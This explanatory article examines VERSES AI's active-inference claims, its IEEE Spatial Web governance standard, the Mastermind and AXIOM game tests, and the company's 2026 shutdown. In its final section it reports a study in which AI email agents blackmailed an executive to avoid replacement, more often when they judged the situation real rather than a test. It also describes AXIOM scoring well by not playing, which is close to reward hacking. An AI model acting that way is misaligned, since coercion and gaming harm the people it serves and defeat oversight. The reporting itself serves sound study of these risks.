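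### Balance with others

René hoped that many agents, each seeking its own equilibrium, would together form "healthy, stable ecosystems". He told Axios that 90% of a person's body consists of autonomous agents that work without the person's input, and that the body constantly seeks balance. But the cells in a body share nearly all their genes and usually live or die together, and even they sometimes become cancerous. Agents that belong to rival companies would have much less in common.

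An ecosystem can also be stable without being good for everything in it. Foxes and rabbits, for example, may coexist for centuries even though the foxes eat the rabbits. Friston and colleagues say that cooperation between people and AI "likely requires avoiding undesirable equilibria", including ones that resemble predator and prey and ones that eliminate a healthy diversity of perspectives. They don't explain how to avoid these equilibria. They also ask who would hold power in such a network and how people would counterbalance its abuse.

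The white paper argues that a network of agents learns more when its members know different things, so its architecture gives it a reason to protect people's individuality. But that reason depends on people being useful sources of information. It would give less protection to somebody with nothing new to report, and it wouldn't rule out treating people badly while continuing to learn from them.

### Rules that agents can read

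René also wanted to make agents governable from outside, through the Spatial Web standards. VERSES had made this case in July 2023 in *The Future of Global AI Governance*, a report with the law firm Dentons and the Spatial Web Foundation. Announcing the report, VERSES (2023) said regulators focused on the companies that develop AI and neglected the systems, which might one day regulate themselves. René said that global standards and an international "sandbox" for testing AI could "harness the immense benefits of AI while safeguarding against its potential perils".

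The report proposed rating AI systems by their intelligence and autonomy, on a scale from narrow AI to superintelligence, and matching each level to a form of governance, ranging from centralised to distributed. It also promoted "law as code", which means converting regulations into a form that machines can read and carry out. *The Future of Global AI Governance*, a companion essay by VERSES, said that the standards "will ensure" explainable systems and compliance with local laws and ethics. This is plausible for a speed limit or a no-fly zone, but it is much harder to see how to encode a duty to take reasonable care, which lawyers argue about case by case.

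The standard, IEEE 2874, provides a common way to describe the world and to control what agents may do in it. According to IEEE (2025), the engineering body that publishes it, it covers:

- a data vocabulary for objects, relationships and activities
- a format for asking what is within a given area
- a way of checking credentials before a person or machine can use a device, place or set of data
- a contract language that both people and machines can read.

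Its two best-known parts are the Hyperspace Modeling Language, which describes people, places and things, and the Hyperspace Transaction Protocol, which attaches permissions and policies to interactions. In a hospital, for example, the language could describe a corridor and state that robots may not use it during emergencies. When the delivery robot requested entry, the protocol would provide for checking its credentials and the current rules. VERSES's example of the standards in use was Flying Forward, a three-year project funded by the European Union. The company said the project's drones flew complex missions while complying with regional laws.

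These controls could be useful, but they apply only to systems that follow the standard. VERSES compared the standards to those for power sockets, which people obey because a plug of the wrong shape does not fit. The comparison would hold if doors, lifts and factory machines rejected every request that didn't comply. An AI that sent persuasive emails or broke into computers could do harm without sending requests to such machines, and an agent with valid credentials could still make a bad decision. The standards also don't favour active inference. George Percivall, vice-chair of the IEEE working group, spoke of using them to keep systems "like ChatGPT" to things "that we think they should be doing".

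IEEE's board approved the standard on 28 May 2025. IEEE lists René as chair of the working group and says the text has the same content as a Spatial Web Foundation document. He led both the company that hoped to benefit from the standard and the group that took it through IEEE. This is not unusual in industry standards, and VERSES (2025) said about 300 people took part over five years. Still, IEEE's approval is not independent evidence that the standard makes AI safe.

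The approved text is also some way from working software. The IEEE P2874 Working Group's *Spatial Web Protocol, Architecture and Governance* describes it as a reference model, which sets out the parts a system needs and the minimum each must do. *IEEE Spatial Web Standard Approved* lists six components. Detailed standards for implementing five of them, including the modelling language and the transaction protocol, were still under development, and the sixth, governance, was to get only a recommended practice. A week after the approval, VERSES said it planned to support the standard in future releases of Genius.

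## 2024 to 2026: the tests, and the end of AI research at VERSES

In February 2024, two months after the open letter, VERSES published a research roadmap that promised to match or exceed leading AI models on standard benchmarks, with less data and less energy. It kept the promise about data, but only on simple games it had designed itself. The standard benchmark it talked about most was Atari, a collection of old video games. Researchers commonly give an agent 100,000 steps to learn each game, and VERSES aimed for 10,000. Its chief technology officer, Hari Thiruvengada, said in a press release (VERSES, 2024) that the Atari results were coming, and VERSES then announced it would release them at the World Economic Forum in Davos. But the company's main research paper of the following May contains no Atari scores and leaves Atari to future work.

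### Codebreaking against language models

While the Atari results were pending, VERSES tested Genius on Mastermind, a game in which a player works out a hidden code of four coloured pegs. After each guess, the player learns how many pegs are the right colour in the right place and how many are the right colour in the wrong place. VERSES's *Genius Outperforms OpenAI Model in Code-Breaking Challenge, Mastermind* compared Genius with o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. Each system played 100 games, with six colours and at most ten guesses per game. A few weeks later, VERSES's *Genius Outperforms DeepSeek R1 in Code-Breaking Challenge, Mastermind* reported 100 games played by R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and reused Genius's earlier scores.

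| | Genius | o1-preview | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games solved | 100% | 71% | 45% |
| Average guesses | 5.6 | 6.1 (solved games only) | 8.5 |
| Total time | 5 min 18 s | 12.5 hours | 26 hours |
| Total cost | $0.05 (estimate) | $263 | $38.94 |

René said in the press release that the first result showed "a critical gap" in language models' ability to handle logical tasks precisely and reliably. The models did play badly. In 25 games with the same hidden code, o1-preview solved 18 and took three to ten guesses. R1 once made the same wrong guess five times, even though the feedback it had received ruled that guess out.

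But beating them at Mastermind is weak evidence for active inference, because the game has only 6<sup>4</sup> = 1,296 possible codes and a short conventional program can solve it. Knuth (1976) proved in *The Computer as Master Mind* that a player can always find the code in five guesses or fewer. For each possible guess, his program counts the codes that would remain after each reply, and it picks the guess whose largest count is smallest. It opens with two pegs of one colour and two of another. If the reply is one peg in the right place, 256 codes remain, and the program repeats the calculation. According to MathWorld, this method takes 4.478 guesses on average, more than one fewer than Genius needed.

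VERSES's own description of Genius is similar. The agent calculates the probability of each colour in each position across all the codes that are still valid, makes a guess, and removes the codes that the feedback rules out. Genius also opened every game with Knuth's pattern, two reds and two blues, which VERSES offered as a sign of "a principled and systematic approach to reasoning". A program from the 1970s was also systematic, and it was not based on a theory of the brain.

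The language models also had a different task. Genius worked from a model that already contained every valid code, whereas o1-preview had a short prompt that named the colours but left out that they could repeat. VERSES had to write a longer prompt for R1, which otherwise kept repeating itself. It did not ask either language model to write a program, although that is the obvious way for one to solve Mastermind. VERSES also measured the costs differently. For Genius, it guessed the cost of running a laptop it already owned, while for o1-preview it used the prices OpenAI charged customers.

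The test does show that a small program built for one problem can be far cheaper than a large general model. Companies with narrow, well-defined problems may find that useful. But the result doesn't support René's argument about AGI, which depends on generality.

### How AXIOM learns

AXIOM was a more serious test, because the agent had to learn its games from the pixels on the screen. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), a team from VERSES and several universities, described it in *AXIOM*. They used no neural networks. AXIOM instead has four mixture models, each of which explains what it receives by sorting it into clusters:

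- The slot mixture model groups pixels into objects by colour and position.
- The identity mixture model sorts objects into types by colour and shape, so that what AXIOM learns about one falling rock applies to the next.
- The transition mixture model holds a library of simple motions, such as falling or sliding, that all objects share.
- The recurrent mixture model predicts which motion and what reward will come next, given where an object is, what is near it and what the player does.

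As the agent plays, AXIOM adds a new cluster to its models whenever no existing one explains something well enough. Every 500 frames, it also looks for pairs of clusters in the recurrent model that it can merge without making its predictions of rewards and motions worse. For example, a player might lose a point each time a ball drops past the paddle, at three different places along the bottom of the screen. AXIOM may start with three clusters and merge them into one that also covers places where the ball has never landed. Merging greatly improves AXIOM's results in some games. In Gold, where the player collects coins and avoids dogs, its total was 190 with merging and 45 without.

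To choose an action, AXIOM simulates 512 sequences of moves, each 32 steps long. It scores each sequence by adding up the predicted rewards, counting later rewards slightly less, and then adding a tenth of the expected information gain. This is expected free energy with reward in place of the preference term. AXIOM, VERSES's best-documented agent, therefore mainly maximises reward. It has no equilibrium to maintain, so its results can't support René's claim that homeostasis makes agents safer.

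### Ten games

Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on Gameworld 10k, a set of ten games that VERSES created with the help of a large language model. The games resemble arcade classics such as Pong and Breakout, but use plain single-coloured shapes. The player gains a point for a success and loses one for a failure. They compared AXIOM with two deep-learning agents known for learning quickly, BBF, which learns the value of actions directly from experience, and DreamerV3, which learns a neural-network model of the game. Each agent played each game ten times with different random seeds, for 10,000 steps per run. The table gives the average total score and the standard deviation between runs.

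| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 ± 19 | −90 ± 5 | −114 ± 20 | −71 ± 16 |
| Bounce | 27 ± 13 | −1 ± 15 | 14 ± 16 | 8 ± 19 |
| Cross | −68 ± 36 | −48 ± 7 | −27 ± 8 | −7 ± 3 |
| Drive | −49 ± 4 | −37 ± 6 | −45 ± 6 | −32 ± 2 |
| Explode | 180 ± 30 | 101 ± 13 | 35 ± 59 | 190 ± 16 |
| Fruits | 182 ± 21 | 86 ± 15 | 60 ± 7 | 200 ± 20 |
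| Gold | 190 ± 18 | −26 ± 12 | −21 ± 10 | 207 ± 17 |
| Hunt | 206 ± 20 | 4 ± 12 | 6 ± 9 | 216 ± 11 |
| Impact | 189 ± 45 | 122 ± 20 | 168 ± 83 | 181 ± 72 |
| Jump | −55 ± 9 | −96 ± 17 | −55 ± 17 | −43 ± 26 |

AXIOM had the best average of the three agents in six games and tied for the best in two. Heins and colleagues write that it did better than its rivals or "on par" with them in every game, but by their figures it came last in Cross and Drive. In Drive, it trailed BBF by more than the spread between runs.

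AXIOM's leads in Gold and Hunt are still impressive. After 100,000 steps in Hunt, BBF did about as well as AXIOM had after 10,000, while DreamerV3 made no measurable progress. In Gold, both rivals eventually learned to play but levelled off below AXIOM. On games like these, René was right that active-inference agents could learn from far less data.

It is less clear how much active inference contributed to AXIOM's performance. Active inference differs from ordinary reward-seeking mainly in its information term, which encourages curiosity. AXIOM scored higher on average without that term in eight of the ten games. Many of these differences are within the spread of scores, so curiosity probably made little difference in most games. Heins and colleagues expect it to matter more in games where rewards are harder to find.

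In Cross, the player has to cross eight lanes of traffic, gaining a point for reaching the other side and losing one for each collision. AXIOM's curiosity hurt its score, because collisions were informative at first and it kept walking into cars. With the information term removed, it stopped trying to cross after a few collisions and earned the best total of any agent in the comparison. That comes close to reward hacking, since the agent improved its score by not playing. An auditor could have found the cause of either failure in AXIOM's clusters, but neither version did what its designers wanted.

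Much of AXIOM's speed seems to come from what its designers built in. It assumes that the world consists of objects, that they move in simple ways, and that each one interacts mainly with whatever is nearest, all of which is true in the games VERSES made. In one variant, the researchers also set the distance at which objects interact by hand, instead of leaving AXIOM to learn it. That version had a better average than both rivals in all ten games, including Cross and Drive. Useful knowledge about a problem is a legitimate advantage, and a model with explicit parts makes it easy to add, but in this case people supplied it. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that their priors are "engineered rather than discovered autonomously", and say that agents would need to find their own before the approach could move on to Atari or Minecraft.

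VERSES released the code and the games, so anyone can repeat the experiment. The company also cited a validation by Soothsayer Analytics, but that firm resold Genius, so it had a commercial interest in a good result.

### Adaptation and efficiency

René had also claimed that active-inference agents adapt while they work. To test this, the researchers changed the colours or shapes of everything on the screen halfway through each game. AXIOM adapted, but no better than the deep-learning agents. It coped well with new shapes, but new colours often lowered its score temporarily because it mistook familiar objects for new ones. DreamerV3 behaved similarly. Neither change seemed to affect BBF, perhaps because it had learned too little by then to lose anything.

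A follow-up experiment is better evidence for René's case. The researchers set AXIOM to ignore colour and recognise objects by shape alone. In Explode, where the player catches falling bombs, this removed the drop in score. It made no difference in Hunt, where prizes and obstacles have the same shape. Even so, the researchers had found the part of the model causing a problem and corrected it without retraining the agent, which is hard to do with a neural network. They could do this because AXIOM stores colour and shape in separate places that its designers had labelled in advance.

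The efficiency results depend on the measure and on which rival agent is being compared. All three agents ran on Nvidia A100 data-centre GPUs.

| | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.3 to 1.6 million | 6.47 million | 420 million |
| Time per step to update the model | 18 ms | 135 ms | 221 ms |
| Time per step to plan | 252 to 534 ms | none | 823 ms |
| Total time per step | 270 to 552 ms | 135 ms | 1,044 ms |

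AXIOM's model is small and quick to update, but planning takes up much of the time this saves. The published scores came from planning with 512 imagined sequences, and at that setting AXIOM took about half as long per step as DreamerV3 and four times as long as BBF. It could probably have used fewer sequences, since the researchers found no significant loss of performance at 64. According to an appendix, a full run took about 30 minutes for both AXIOM and BBF. That is hard to reconcile with the per-step times, because 10,000 steps at AXIOM's 552 ms would take 92 minutes.

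The paper gives no figure for energy use, although the white paper had argued that active inference would not need GPUs. The researchers also did not compare AXIOM with an LLM. Their experiment shows that a carefully structured agent can learn simple games from less data than two deep-learning agents needed, which is a good research result but much weaker than the open letter's claims.

### From AGI to business software

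By this time VERSES was presenting its agents more as a companion to LLMs than as a replacement. After the R1 test, it wrote that language models may be useful for mathematics and coding, and that it imagined Genius agents as the "orchestrator" of other systems, calling on each for what it does best. René had already named cybersecurity, fraud detection and financial forecasting as uses for Genius. Companies in these fields might well pay for an agent that reports how sure it is and keeps learning as conditions change. But Mastermind is weak evidence that Genius could do the job, because the game's rules never change and its hints are always true, while fraudsters change tactics and supply false information.

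VERSES also applied its "digital brain" to robotics and announced a "Robotics Breakthrough" with a robot in Habitat, a simulator of household environments. Robots are a natural application for a theory about perception and action. A simulated home is much easier for a robot to work in than a real one, where sensors fail and objects slip.

None of this brought in enough money. René and Mapes left their jobs and the board in February 2026, and VERSES said their reasons were personal. David Scott, a former marketing executive at Amazon Web Services, took over as interim chief executive. He said he was confident in the technology and would look for revenue quickly, starting with financial services.

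Four months later, on 18 June, VERSES (2026) announced that it would stop all its AI research and development. It blamed limited capital, market conditions, the state of its products and the time they would need to earn revenue. Scott said the company had already faced "extreme liquidity constraints" when he arrived, and that he had tried to raise money, merge the company or sell its assets but had not completed a deal. Friston resigned as chief scientist. Thiruvengada and the company's president, James Hendrickson, also resigned after disagreements with the board, including over unpaid wages.

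The Cboe Canada exchange suspended trading in the shares at the close of the next day and began a 90-day review of whether to delist them, according to Stockwatch's *Verses AI suspended by Cboe* (2026). At the last price of 38 Canadian cents, the company was worth about C$3.7 million. René does not appear to have commented publicly on the closure.

The collapse of VERSES counts against René's judgement of how close the technology was. The white paper's original timetable put AGI at December 2026, but by June the company could no longer afford to wait for a business product, let alone AGI. The collapse doesn't refute active inference, because many companies run out of money even though their science is sound.

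### Deep learning since 2024

René's case also depended on the beliefs that deep learning could not go beyond its training data and that people would struggle to control it. The first belief now looks doubtful. In *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025), Google DeepMind reported that a system built on its Gemini language models had made progress on the kissing number, a long-studied problem in geometry. This is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. Mathematicians had found an arrangement of 592 spheres in 11 dimensions, and AlphaEvolve found one of 593. The language models wrote and revised programs to search for arrangements, and a separate program scored the results.

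No training data could have contained the new arrangement, because nobody had found it. The models presumably built on known mathematics, but that is also how mathematicians go beyond what they have learned. Five months earlier, VERSES had used Mastermind to argue that the limits of language models were "inherent". René told Axios in 2024 that he saw no evidence that models like GPT-4 could go beyond what they had learned. That may have been fair at the time, but he was wrong to treat it as a limit of the whole approach. He still has a point about learning on the job, which a model with fixed weights cannot do by itself.

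His worry about control has held up much better. For *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025), Anthropic tested 16 leading models from several developers as email agents at fictional companies. When a model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair, it often threatened to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of trials in one version of the test. Anthropic said at the time that it had seen no such case in real use. But in a variant that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the trials where it concluded that the situation was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test.

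An active-inference agent would make a judgement like this easier to see. Suppose its operators tell it that a security test is a simulation, but have connected it to the internet by mistake. The agent starts out 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation, then sees something 100 times as likely in the real world. By Bayes' rule, the probability that its surroundings are real rises to only about 9%. A monitor could read that number and stop the test. Whether the agent stopped by itself would depend on how strongly its designers had made it prefer not to break into real systems. VERSES tested its agents on Mastermind and its ten arcade games, where there was nothing to break into, so the results are no evidence that those agents would have behaved better.
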